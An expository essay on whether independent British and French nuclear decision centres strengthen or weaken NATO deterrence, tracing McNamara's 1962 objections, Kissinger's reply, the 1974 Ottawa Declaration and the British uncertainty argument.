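# Do several independent decision centres strengthen or weaken nuclear deterrence?

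## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Nuclear deterrence is the use of a nuclear threat to dissuade another state from attacking. The United States, Britain and France are the three nuclear-armed members of NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe. Each government is a decision centre, meaning that it can order the use of its own weapons without another state's consent. Strategists call Britain and France "second centres" because the United States has by far the largest force and gives the alliance its main nuclear guarantee. Politicians and scholars have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether the extra centres strengthen or weaken deterrence.

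In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called small, independently operated nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, likely to become obsolete and lacking in credibility. In the Ottawa Declaration of 1974, the NATO allies said the British and French forces had a deterrent role of their own. NATO has kept that position in its documents ever since, according to the Centre for European Reform's policy brief *Bridging the Channel* (2021).

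The case for second centres rests on the uncertainty argument, the claim that an aggressor is more cautious when several governments might each respond with nuclear weapons. As Hoell (2026) puts it in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, London or Paris might still strike even if Washington held back. But a government able to act when Washington hesitates can also act when Washington has good reason to hesitate. It might misread a warning of attack, or escalate a war that the United States was trying to contain. Supporters and critics are therefore talking about the same power, and much depends on whether the added risk makes an adversary more careful or leads it to strike first.

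### How deterrence works

A government considering an attack weighs the gain it hopes for, G, against the harm it would suffer from nuclear retaliation, C, multiplied by the chance of retaliation, q. The attack is unattractive when q × C is greater than G. All three quantities are the adversary's own estimates, so a British prime minister who is resolved to retaliate will not deter Moscow unless Moscow believes it.

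British policy follows this reasoning. *The UK’s nuclear deterrent*, a government guide for parliamentarians, says the aim is for adversaries to know that attacking Britain would bring them far more harm than benefit. But the government is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons. An adversary that knew the exact threshold could stop just short of it.

A second decision centre might deter an attack that one centre alone would not, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an adversary values a territory at a quarter of the loss that nuclear retaliation would bring, so it holds back only if it puts the chance of retaliation above 25 per cent. It puts the chance of an American response at 20 per cent and of a British one at 10 per cent. If the two governments decide independently, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or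 28 per cent, and the adversary holds back. If London would respond only when Washington did too, the chance stays at 20 per cent and the adversary attacks. Decisions that tend to go the same way are called correlated decisions, and extra centres add less to deterrence when their decisions are correlated.

The same calculation applies to mistakes. If each of two governments has a 1 per cent chance of ordering nuclear use in a crisis because of a false alarm or a misjudgment, the chance that at least one does so is almost 2 per cent.

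Comparing G with q × C also leaves out what the adversary expects to happen if it does nothing. Ellison and Tielemans (2026) argue in *Europeanising NATO* that stability means both sides are cautious because both have deadly weapons, and that it requires Russia's leaders to feel safe enough not to consider a nuclear attack on Europe. A leader who expects an attack soon may think waiting is more dangerous than striking first. Striking first for that reason is called pre-emption. A second centre could raise the adversary's expected losses from attacking and, in a bad crisis, its expected losses from waiting as well.

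### Promises to allies

Most NATO members have no nuclear weapons and rely on extended deterrence, a nuclear state's promise to use its weapons to defend an ally. This promise is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on oneself, because keeping it could bring nuclear retaliation on the protector's own cities. CER found this doubt widespread in Central Europe, where governments had worried that Donald Trump would not send troops to defend them, let alone risk American cities.

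Evidence from allies gives little reason to think a British or French promise would be more believable than an American one. In 2018 interviews cited by CER, none of the more than 20 Estonian and Latvian policymakers and military leaders said they believed Britain or France would provide credible nuclear deterrence against Russia if the Baltic states needed it. Part of the reason was conventional strength, because front-line governments treated troop deployments as a measure of commitment. In 2021 the United States had 64,000 troops in Europe, while Britain had 900 in Estonia and 150 in Poland. However, deterrence depends on Russia's view, and Russia may take the possibility of a British response more seriously than Estonia does.

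Alliances of this kind produce two opposite fears: abandonment, in which an ally is left undefended, and entrapment, in which it is pulled into another's war. Abandonment need not involve bad faith. Hoell describes a case in which a war in the Indo-Pacific draws American forces away from Europe, and Russia gambles that the United States will not run nuclear risks in two regions at once. A national nuclear force gives Britain or France some insurance against that. It also gives the United States a reason to fear entrapment, because a nuclear exchange begun by France could draw in American forces whether or not the United States wanted to fight. Measures that reduce one fear often increase the other. For example, tighter American control over allied weapons would lower the risk of entrapment but leave the allies more exposed to abandonment.

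### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. A second-strike force is one that can survive such an attack and retaliate. Submarines suit this role because they are hard to find. Missiles in fixed silos are easier to locate. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that one missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so in a crisis leaders may come under pressure to fire their own missiles before they lose them.

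Second decision centres complicate a first strike because an attacker that destroyed one ally's forces would still face those of the others. Hoell counts this among the main arguments for such centres, but also warns that a small arsenal may be too easy to destroy, or too weak to get through an enemy's defences, to threaten a major power with unacceptable losses.

Deterrence depends on what a nuclear force can target as well as on whether it survives. Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's military forces, and countervalue targeting at its cities, economy or centres of state power. A serious counterforce attack on a large nuclear state needs many accurate warheads and good intelligence about where the targets are. A British submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads and Russia has a stockpile of about 4,400, so Britain cannot hope to disarm Russia, but it can threaten to destroy Russian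 cities and seats of government.

That threat is easy to believe if Russia has already devastated Britain, but much harder to believe as an answer to a Russian advance into Estonia, because Russia could reply by destroying British cities. France keeps one intermediate option, a group of air-launched weapons intended to deliver a final warning before any larger strike. Britain gave up its last shorter-range nuclear weapons in 1998. Both countries plan for what Ellison and Tielemans call minimum sufficiency, although strategists don't agree on how much is enough.

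### Who can give the order

In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. A National Security Council paper first set out this rule in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president does not need the agreement of Congress or military leaders, and that neither can overrule the order. The president may consult allies, depending on the crisis, but does not need their permission. If missiles were on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

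In Britain only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain's nuclear force has been committed to the defence of NATO since 1962, but the prime minister still decides whether to use it. In France the president gives the order. France has never committed its nuclear forces to NATO, and it stays out of the Nuclear Planning Group, where the other allies discuss nuclear policy. NATO itself has no warheads and no power to launch any.

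The three forces differ greatly in size. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, with Russia for comparison. "Stockpile" means warheads available for military use, excluding retired ones. "Deployed" means warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Main delivery systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 land-based intercontinental missiles; 14 submarines with up to 280 missiles; 65 nuclear-capable bombers; fighter aircraft with about 200 shorter-range bombs |
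| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 submarines, with 48 missiles for the 3 in service at any time |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 submarines, with 48 missiles for the 3 in service at any time; about 50 Rafale aircraft with cruise missiles |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 land-based intercontinental missiles; 13 submarines with up to 208 missiles; about 60 bombers; many shorter-range systems |

Britain and France together have 515 warheads, roughly a seventh of the American stockpile and less than an eighth of the Russian one. Both stockpiles are likely to grow. The British government raised its ceiling to 260 warheads in 2021 and stopped publishing details of its stockpile. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add warheads and no longer disclose its total.

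A state can control the decision to launch its nuclear weapons even if it depends on another state to supply them. Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, and has bought the right to 58 of them. A long break with Washington would make the British force harder to maintain. The UK government still describes the force as fully operationally independent, and Britain is a decision centre under the definition used here because no American official has to approve a launch.

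### Hosting weapons and commanding them

Several European countries have nuclear weapons on their soil without being decision centres. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. In a war, some host countries' aircraft could carry these bombs, but the weapons stay in American custody until then and only the US president can release them. A host government could refuse to let its pilots fly, but it could not order a strike that Washington opposed, so an adversary does not face a separate German or Belgian nuclear decision.

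Britain is buying at least 12 F-35A aircraft that could carry American nuclear bombs in a crisis. The prime minister would still control Britain's own nuclear-armed submarines, but the United States would control those bombs. The new aircraft therefore would not add a decision centre, though they may be useful to the alliance in other ways.

The French plans of 2026 call for the same care. Under the policy of "forward deterrence", which Macron announced on 2 March, France may temporarily send aircraft of its nuclear forces to Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden, according to *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. The partners gain a greater stake in French deterrence, but command and control stay French, as Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) makes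 clear. The deployments would not make Poland a decision centre, though they could change Moscow's estimate of whether France would fight for it.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no cases in which to compare alliances with one decision centre against alliances with several. The years of peace don't offer a clean comparison either, because the United States had nuclear weapons before Britain or France did and its forces have backed the alliance ever since. If Moscow was cautious, the American arsenal alone might explain it. Hoell therefore calls the deterrent value of the British and French forces mostly theoretical, and expects it to be first tested in practice only if the American guarantee disappears.

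A deeper obstacle is that deterrence works in an adversary's mind. When no attack comes, the adversary may have feared retaliation or may never have wanted to attack. Ellison and Tielemans accept that nuclear weapons have probably produced a general sense of caution between Russia and the West, but deny this shows that American extended deterrence is preventing any particular Russian action today. Fighting does not settle the question either. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both countries took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional. Observers can cite the restraint as proof that deterrence worked or the strikes on the bases as proof that it failed.

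Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Formal models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions about an adversary, but not whether those assumptions are true. Simulations put people or computer programs into invented crises where no lives are at risk, and statistical studies have to extrapolate from wars and disputes that did not escalate to nuclear use. Soviet and Russian documents are the most direct evidence of what the adversary believed, although officials also write to impress allies, enemies and their own superiors. The technical and diplomatic history of the British and French forces is much more certain. It can show what the forces cost, whether they could reach their targets and how well the allies coordinated them, but not how much any of this mattered to the leaders in Moscow.

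## McNamara's case against independent forces, 1962

McNamara first made his case in a secret speech to NATO's foreign and defence ministers in Athens on 5 May 1962. He gave a public version on 16 June at the University of Michigan's graduation ceremony in Ann Arbor. Britain already had nuclear bombers, and France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and was building aircraft to carry such weapons. McNamara wanted to persuade the allies that national forces like these were not enough to protect Europe, contrary to what some Europeans argued.

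McNamara's objection to independent forces began with a plan for fighting a nuclear war. People remember his speeches for their list of faults in small forces, but some items on the list make little sense without that plan.

### A controlled war needs one authority

In the autumn of 1961 McNamara sent President Kennedy a memorandum recommending that the United States respond to a Soviet attack by first striking Soviet military forces rather than cities, while holding back enough weapons to destroy the cities later. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, its historians' account of the declassified record, describes this as a variant of counterforce, and it became known as the no-cities strategy. To support it, McNamara asked for 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 656 submarine-based Polaris missiles by mid-1967.

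In the same memorandum he rejected "minimum deterrence", a fairly small force aimed only at population centres. If war came anyway, such a force could do nothing to limit the damage or end the fighting on acceptable terms. It would also not protect America's allies. Minimum deterrence was the most that Britain or France could afford, so McNamara had ruled out their kind of force for the United States before he criticised it in public.

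In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) presented the strategy to his Michigan audience as a way to give the Soviet Union a reason for restraint. Even after a surprise attack, NATO would have enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society. A Soviet leader whose cities were still standing would have a reason to spare American and European cities, but only as long as nobody carried out the threat to destroy his own.

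An ally acting alone could ruin an attempt to spare cities in a nuclear war. Suppose the Soviet Union attacks NATO airfields, the United States replies against Soviet missile bases, and neither side attacks cities. The British government, fearing that its bombers will not survive another day, sends them to Moscow. The Soviet government now has little reason to spare London. It may not believe that Washington had no part in the raid, so New York is in danger too. If the raid has killed the Soviet leaders, there may be nobody left who can order a ceasefire. McNamara concluded that the targets in a general nuclear war formed an "indivisible" system, and he wanted one central authority to direct both the attack on Soviet nuclear forces and the forces held in reserve.

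The administration also hoped the no-cities doctrine would make its promise to defend Europe more credible. A president would hesitate to start a nuclear exchange that was certain to destroy American cities, but might risk one if both sides could spare each other's cities. According to *In the Shadow of MAD* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, officials hoped Soviet leaders would conclude that even a conventional attack on Western Europe might bring American nuclear retaliation. Washington therefore saw British and French forces as a threat to the restraint that was supposed to make extended deterrence work.

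All of this required Soviet cooperation, and there was little sign of any. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), an internal review of McNamara's statements, recorded no known Soviet response to the offer. The reviewers could not see how Soviet forces would destroy American bases without serious damage to cities, or how American commanders would tell an attack on bases from an attack on cities. If Soviet forces were going to hit cities from the start, a British raid on Moscow could not have provoked them into doing so.

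### The charges against small forces

McNamara doubted that a force aimed at cities would deter anyone if it was small, inaccurate or easy to hit on the ground or in the air, because a major power could find ways to counter it. Soviet air defences and attacks on British airfields would reduce the damage Moscow expected to suffer, even if London was certain to retaliate. In Athens he also told the ministers that such a force might deter its owner from standing firm. A government that could lose all its bombers in minutes, and whose cities would then be exposed, might back down sooner than its allies wanted.

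The charge of inviting pre-emption was more serious because it implied that a second centre could leave the alliance worse off. McNamara argued that a small force would invite a first strike if Moscow thought the force was likely to act on its own. The danger is greatest when the force is vulnerable. McNamara had made a similar complaint about America's own bombers early in 1962, in a statement that the Joint Chiefs of Staff quote. Bombers on the ground were soft, concentrated targets. They depended on warning to survive, and commanders had to send them to attack very early in a war. A government with only bombers must therefore decide quickly, and an adversary that knows this has a reason to act even faster.

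A force that can survive an attack creates less pressure to strike first. By 1966 McNamara was arguing that better-protected Soviet missiles were not necessarily bad for the United States, because they gave Moscow less reason to strike first in a crisis. By the same reasoning, his warning about small forces applies much more to bombers on British airfields in 1962 than to the submarines that Britain and France acquired later.

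The warning about pre-emption is also hard to reconcile with the claim that small forces lack credibility. An adversary would have reason to attack British airfields first only if it thought Britain might fire. Both claims can be true if the adversary is unsure. A 10 per cent chance of losing Moscow might be too low to deter an invasion that promised large gains, yet high enough in a crisis to prompt a strike on a few airfields. But attacking British airfields would mean war with NATO, so Soviet leaders would have to expect either that the United States would stay out or that war was coming anyway. Formal models help show how often those conditions could arise.

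McNamara then argued that a small force would be of little use once a war had begun. Using it against the cities of a major power would be "tantamount to suicide", he said, and using it against military targets would hardly affect the outcome. The point about military targets is easy to accept, since the United States was planning to have more than 1,600 missiles available to attack them. But the point about suicide also applied to the United States once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, which is why Europeans doubted the American promise. Under the no-cities doctrine, the United States might avoid this problem by attacking military targets first. A small force had no such option, although fear of retaliation against its cities would no longer restrain an owner whose cities had already been destroyed.

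The charges of expense and obsolescence depend on the history of particular bombers and missiles, but McNamara also wanted the allies to spend more on conventional forces. He thought the most likely attacks in Europe were too small for a nuclear threat to be believable, and he wanted stronger conventional forces to meet them. He told the Michigan audience that the Soviet advantage in such forces was not overwhelming, and that NATO had more men under arms than the Soviet Union and its European satellites. Spending on nuclear bombers left Britain and France with less money for troops. Eighteen months later, in *NATO Ministerial Meeting*, McNamara (1963) was still chiding the European allies for spending too little on their own defence.

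McNamara also argued that each new national force encourages others. American officials and strategists called this the "Nth country problem", where N is the number of states that might eventually have nuclear weapons. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at the American research institute RAND, wrote that a nuclear war might start by accident, through miscalculation or by deliberate choice. A third country might also provoke a war between the two superpowers for its own purposes, which Kahn called "catalytic war". Each new nuclear state adds a government that could make a mistake or draw the superpowers into a war.

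The dangers Kahn described can arise even if the new nuclear state is friendly, since a frightened friend may have good reasons for wanting a superpower on its side. According to the State Department, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, raised a related worry in 1962 when he complained that a draft of national security policy paid dangerously little attention to "uncontrolled nuclear weapons systems".

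However, the charge came late as an argument against Britain, which had tested its first bomb in 1952. Any encouragement Britain gave France had already had its effect. McNamara's point was stronger as a warning about the states that might come next, above all West Germany, which could reasonably ask why it should do without weapons that its neighbours considered essential.

### From Athens to Ann Arbor

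The two speeches share most of their reasoning and some of their wording. In both, McNamara said that nuclear war should be approached much like earlier conventional wars, with the enemy's military forces as the main target. He told the ministers in Athens more about the studies behind this. In a passage that the Joint Chiefs of Staff quote, he said that aiming only at cities, or at a mixture of civil and military targets, had "serious limitations" both for deterring a war and for fighting one. The criticism of mixed targeting also applied to the United States. The Eisenhower administration had approved the country's first unified nuclear war plan in December 1960. That plan followed an "optimum mix" of targets, and its replacement took effect only in June 1962.

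McNamara also changed his summary of the charges. In Athens he described weak independent forces as expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility. In Ann Arbor he put the word "dangerous" in front. The three original faults mainly hurt the owner. If Britain buys an expensive deterrent that does not deter, British taxpayers lose money and the alliance loses some troops it might have had. By calling the forces dangerous, McNamara went beyond a complaint about waste and publicly claimed that second decision centres made all the allies less safe.

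British ministers had seemed content after Athens. Harold Watkinson, the minister of defence, told Parliament on 9 May that it had been an "excellent meeting" (Hansard, 1962). NATO's ministers had adopted a British proposal for a committee in which all the allies could exchange information about nuclear defence. Their communiqué, reproduced in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), also recorded firm assurances from Britain and the United States that their strategic forces would go on defending the alliance against threats too large for the forces committed to NATO. So the allies publicly counted on the British force at the same meeting where McNamara privately told them that such forces were of little use.

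*Promise and Power*, Shapley's (1993) biography of McNamara, describes outrage in London and Paris at his public attack on independent nuclear forces. Officials there thought Washington was using the no-cities policy to end their independent control of their own weapons. For France, this was a direct challenge to a programme still under construction. Britain's difficulty was that it relied on close nuclear cooperation with the United States, which had just appeared to call the British force useless.

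McNamara then denied that he had meant Britain. His denial relied on the phrase "operating independently". British bombers did not operate independently in the sense that they had targets in a joint plan with the US Strategic Air Command. But in a memorandum of 24 May 1962, between the two speeches, the State Department had said that McNamara's remarks applied equally to Britain.

In light of the memorandum, the denial looks like diplomacy, but it rests on a real distinction. A joint target plan reduces the risk that allied bombers will attack the wrong places or get in each other's way. The British prime minister can still launch without American consent, or refuse to launch when Washington asks. If McNamara objected to bad coordination, Britain had gone a long way towards meeting his objection, but if he objected to a second government having the power to decide, the objection applied to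 Britain as much as to France.

### The retreat from no-cities

McNamara was losing confidence in the strategy before he announced it publicly. On a memorandum from the weeks before his Ann Arbor speech, he wrote that comparing the two sides' military positions after a general nuclear war was not meaningful to him when each could destroy the other's civilisation. In November 1962 he ranked counterforce below the need for a protected force that could destroy Soviet urban society in retaliation. By 1963 he was giving more weight to "assured destruction", the ability to inflict that destruction even after a well-executed Soviet surprise attack.

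McNamara had several reasons to retreat from the no-cities strategy. Besides the anger in Europe, Shapley points to the suspicion that a plan to destroy Soviet weapons was really a plan to strike first. The plan also set no limit on the number of missiles it required. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, explains that the more weapons the United States built to destroy Soviet forces, the more the Soviet Union could be expected to build, and that many of the important targets were in or near cities anyway. By 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that McNamara had "outwardly fallen back" from no-cities.

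The retreat affects some of the charges against small forces much more than others.

| Charge | Does it need the no-cities strategy? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An independent strike would wreck a controlled war | Yes, in its 1962 form | Soviet willingness to spare cities |
| A small force aimed at cities may not deter | No | Whether the weapons survive and reach their targets, and how much Moscow wants what it would gain |
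| It invites pre-emption | No | How vulnerable it is, and whether Moscow expects its owner to act alone |
| Using it on cities is suicide | No | Whether the owner's own cities are still standing |
| Using it on military targets is negligible | Partly | Whether destroying enemy forces is the purpose of the war |
| It is expensive and ages quickly | No | The technical record and the value of conventional forces |
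| It encourages other states | No | Whether other governments follow the example |

The largest change was that McNamara's disagreement with Britain and France became less about whether to threaten cities than about how much destruction the threat required. In 1962 he could say that British and French planners were wrong to target cities. After 1963 he judged whether America's own deterrent was adequate by how much of Soviet society it could destroy. His officials settled on 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Neither Britain nor France could be sure of doing that much damage. But a Soviet leader had less to gain from conquering Britain than from defeating the whole alliance, so the threat of a smaller loss might have been enough to protect Britain.

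The retreat from counterforce was less complete in American war plans than in McNamara's speeches. When he set out assured destruction in 1963, he noted that the calculation did not reflect how targets would actually be chosen if deterrence failed, and the targeting guidance for the following year's war plan stayed close to the counterforce priorities of 1962. American commanders might still have tried to keep a nuclear war limited, and a British or French attack on Soviet cities could still have prevented them from doing so.

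The risk of misunderstanding is also an argument for central control, even without any plan to spare cities. In Ann Arbor, McNamara warned that governments "disturbingly often" act on a misunderstanding of the facts, and misjudge how others will react. His warning wasn't specific to small forces and applies to every decision centre. Any effort to stop a war early, whether nuclear or conventional, depends on the adversary knowing who can agree to stop and whether the others will go along. A second government with its own weapons makes that harder to know. That government might also notice a mistake by Washington, but it could do little about an American launch except try to talk the president out of it.

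### Kissinger's reply

Henry Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard, argued in "NATO's Nuclear Dilemma" (*The Reporter*, March 1963) that the list of technical faults hid Washington's main objection, which was its fear that an ally would draw it into a nuclear war. By his reasoning, if British and French weapons had been cheap, modern and impossible to destroy, the Americans would have disliked them even more, because Britain and France would have been readier to use them.

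McNamara's own words give the charge some support. He told the Michigan audience that the allies would find it "intolerable" if part of the strategic force were launched in isolation from America's main striking power. He was objecting to an ally starting or widening a nuclear war on its own, however good its weapons were. But Washington could fear entrapment and still be right about the other faults. Bombers on open airfields were vulnerable whatever its motives for saying so. The fear was also reasonable, since a nuclear exchange between France and the Soviet Union could have killed millions of Americans, who had no say in choosing the French government.

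Kissinger's charge also raises a difficulty for McNamara, because if Washington feared that a French strike could pull it into a war, Moscow had to consider the same possibility. A Soviet leader might discount a small French force by itself and still worry that France would draw in the American arsenal. The danger of entrapment would then help deter Moscow. McNamara could reply that this same worry would lead Moscow to strike first in a severe crisis.

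Kissinger proposed that the alliance accept more than one centre of decision and coordinate them politically, instead of trying to put every weapon under American control. The governments would agree in advance on the purposes for which they might fight, and each would keep the final decision over its own weapons. Hoell lists Kissinger's article among early works arguing that the spread of nuclear weapons could be stabilising in some form, although these writers disagreed about how many states should have them.

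Such an arrangement can reduce the risk that an ally will use nuclear weapons for a cause the others reject, or without knowing what the others are doing. It can't guarantee that governments will keep to the agreed policy during a war, because they are separate centres only if they can depart from it. Close coordination may also make their decisions more correlated, which would weaken the case for having several centres. The allies could coordinate more loosely, but they would then still face the risk that worried McNamara.

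## The Ottawa Declaration and the case for a second centre

On 19 June 1974 NATO's foreign ministers met in Ottawa and approved a Declaration on Atlantic Relations for the alliance's twenty-fifth anniversary. Heads of government signed it in Brussels a week later. By endorsing the British and French forces in the declaration, the allies came round to something like the view that Henry Kissinger, by then the American secretary of state, had taken in 1963. They did not give the uncertainty argument as their reason, though later writers often treat the declaration as the moment when NATO adopted that argument.

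### What the allies agreed in paragraph 6

The endorsement is a single clause in a sentence about sharing the burden of defence. In the text published by NATO (1974), the European members promise to contribute enough to deter an attack and, if necessary, repel it. The same sentence states that they provide three-quarters of the alliance's conventional strength in Europe, and that two unnamed members, Britain and France, have nuclear forces "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own" that strengthen the deterrence of the whole alliance.

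The allies did not explain how the two forces strengthen deterrence. Britain and France add warheads, give the Soviet Union more targets to destroy in a first strike, and may care more than the United States about what happens in Europe. The wording could fit any of these reasons or the uncertainty argument, but the allies wrote nothing in the paragraph about separate decisions or an aggressor's calculations.

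In the paragraphs before it, the allies accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached near equality in strategic weapons, and they called the American contribution to their security "indispensable", so the European forces could not be taken for a replacement. They also described their common defence as "one and indivisible". McNamara had used "indivisible" in 1962 for a system of targets that he believed only one authority could direct. The allies applied the word to their commitment to one another, while accepting that three governments would each control nuclear weapons.

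### How American policy changed

In April 1961 the Kennedy administration adopted a policy directive, quoted by Hoell, that called it "desirable" for Britain to leave "the nuclear deterrent business" in the long run. The directive also ruled out helping France acquire nuclear weapons. Britain was counting on Skybolt, an American air-launched missile, to keep its bombers useful. Under the directive, if Washington cancelled Skybolt, it was not to prolong the bombers' life by other means.

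Twenty months later Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris, the missile carried by American submarines and a better weapon than Skybolt. Skybolt had run into technical trouble, and in December 1962 Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau in the Bahamas. He offered to share the cost of finishing Skybolt for the Royal Air Force or to supply a different air-launched missile, but Macmillan turned both down and asked for Polaris. Macmillan led Kennedy to believe that he would resign without it, and the administration did not want his government to fall. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had complained that autumn that Washington could not talk to the French or West German leaders, and asked, "do you want to take Macmillan away and leave us nobody?" Kennedy made the sale to save a friendly government, and there is little sign that he had come to see a second centre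 as good for deterrence.

Under the terms set out in *The British Bomb and NATO* (Davis, 2015), Britain would assign its Polaris force to NATO, target it according to NATO plans, and use it to defend the alliance "in all circumstances", except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. That exception is the formal basis of Britain's position as a decision centre, because the British government alone judges when it applies. Britain later bought Trident on the same terms, which Tony Blair repeated in a letter to President George W. Bush.

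Kennedy offered France Polaris on the same terms, and President Charles de Gaulle refused on 14 January 1963. France did not yet have submarines or warheads to go with the missiles, so the offer was worth much less to France than to Britain. De Gaulle also doubted that France could use the exception to pull its weapons out of an allied command "during the unheard of moments of the atomic apocalypse", because its force would depend on its connections with the other forces. Trying to withdraw the weapons might paralyse them just when France needed them.

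De Gaulle's objection is serious, because a government that can act alone only in peacetime hardly counts as a decision centre. Britain tried to meet it through its command arrangements. In 1967 the defence secretary, Denis Healey, assured the prime minister that the chain of command for firing would stay under British control, and that no submarine commander could fire without the prime minister's authority. Davis doubts that the arrangement would have worked so neatly.

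Even after Nassau, American officials hoped to absorb the British and French nuclear forces. They proposed a NATO fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries, which one government memorandum described as a possible way to end both countries' Polaris forces. The allies eventually shelved the proposal. By the late 1960s the negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had recognised Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states, and the new president, Richard Nixon, wanted to help the French.

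The US State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, a collection of document summaries, traces Nixon's change of policy. Early in 1973 he ordered limited interim help for the French missile programme. On 1 June he met President Georges Pompidou in Reykjavik, told him that the United States had an interest in independent French and British nuclear capabilities, and offered help without any "political price". Because Nixon was speaking privately, with only Pompidou to please, this is the best evidence that US strategic thinking had changed. It's less clear how carefully anyone had examined the question. Officials completed studies of nuclear policy towards France in May, but the department's historians found no record that the senior committee responsible ever met to discuss them.

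American help with French nuclear weapons soon came to depend on political relations. After a dispute with France at an energy conference in Washington, the Defense Department planned in March 1974 to freeze or slow its help with French missiles and nuclear safety. The allies met in Ottawa three months later. In February 1975 Kissinger told the defence secretary that they should "dribble this out", so that the United States would look forthcoming but keep "control and leverage". President Gerald Ford authorised a programme of missile assistance that year, and by August Kissinger was admitting to the French that there had been "footdragging". By then American officials preferred France to have nuclear weapons, but they also liked the leverage they gained from France needing their help.

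### A diplomatic settlement

The declaration grew out of a proposal Kissinger made in April 1973, in what he called the Year of Europe. He wanted a new statement of Atlantic relations covering politics and economics as well as defence, partly to resist pressure at home to withdraw American troops. France objected to tying its security to arguments about trade and money. In September it offered its own draft, largely about defence.

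French ministers wanted such a text because the superpowers had just signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war, and Paris feared that Washington and Moscow would put their own safety ahead of Europe's. France also wanted American troops to stay in Europe and the allies to acknowledge that French nuclear weapons were worth having. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of Kissinger's advisers, told him on 26 September that the defence language "looks like a pretty good basis for proceeding", according to the US State Department's *Western Europe Regional, 1973–1976*. The allies then used the French draft as a basis for their discussions.

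The later arguments over the draft seem to have been about issues other than British and French nuclear forces. A week before the Ottawa meeting, The Irish News (1974) reported that Britain and its eight Common Market partners had failed to settle their differences over the draft at a secret meeting in Bonn. Close to the end, the United States and France were still working on the paragraph on consultation, paragraph 11. At a news conference printed in *North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting Adopts Declaration on Atlantic Relations* (1974), Kissinger explained that the two governments had needed to agree whether consultation was a legal duty or a habit of good allies. He thought it could only be a habit. Reporters also asked him about the Middle East, Japan and a wiretapping inquiry, but British and French nuclear forces did not come up.

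The clause on those forces gave each of the three nuclear governments something it wanted. Theatrum Belli's *Reconnaissance de la dissuasion française par l’Alliance atlantique à la conférence d’Ottawa*, an article published on a French military history site, stresses that France won recognition without rejoining NATO's military command or giving up any control over its weapons. The United States got France's signature on a text that called American forces indispensable and committed Europeans to paying their share. Britain got an endorsement it could quote to Parliament.

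The wording therefore looks mainly like a diplomatic settlement, although Nixon's remarks to Pompidou suggest that it also reflected a strategic judgement that he, at least, had already made. It shows that the United States no longer publicly opposed the two forces. It is very weak evidence on whether those forces deterred Moscow, because the governments were bargaining with one another and not studying Soviet planning.

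### Where the uncertainty argument comes from

The uncertainty argument came from British ministers, some years after Britain had built its bomb. In the 1950s Winston Churchill and Harold Macmillan had mostly argued that nuclear weapons would give Britain influence in Washington. They also wanted to ensure that the Soviet targets most dangerous to Britain would be attacked in the first hours of a war. British officials began to talk about a second centre in the 1960s. Denis Healey, defending the decision to keep Polaris, said an alliance gained enormously from "more than one centre of decision for the first use of nuclear weapons". Britain did not build its force to complicate Soviet calculations, though this later justification can still be correct.

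Francis Pym, the Conservative defence secretary, made the argument more sharply in Parliament on 24 January 1980. He said that Soviet leaders facing two decision-makers would see a greater chance that one of them would use nuclear weapons, and that the risk would be "inescapably higher and less calculable".

Pym was making two claims. The risk is higher if at least one response becomes more likely, and less calculable if Soviet leaders become less sure how likely a response is. Suppose they had thought the chance of a response was about 20 per cent, and now think it could be anywhere between 10 and 30. The middle of the range is still 20. The wider range may worry a cautious leader because the chance could be as high as 30 per cent, but a gambler may act on the hope that it is only 10.

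The Ministry of Defence set out the case most fully in July 1980, in *The Future United Kingdom Strategic Nuclear Deterrent Force* (Defence Open Government Document 80/23), which explained the decision to buy Trident. The ministry started from the aim of influencing an aggressor before any war, including a conventional one. It said it had great confidence in the American guarantee, but argued that a future Soviet leadership, perhaps different in character or under pressure at home, might believe it could impose its will on Europe without a strategic nuclear war with the United States. A British force would guard against that mistake. Using it would be as agonising for London as for Washington, but aggression in Europe would threaten Britain's survival directly. An adversary would therefore find the alliance "a harder one to predict and a more dangerous one to assail" than if only the United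 States could retaliate.

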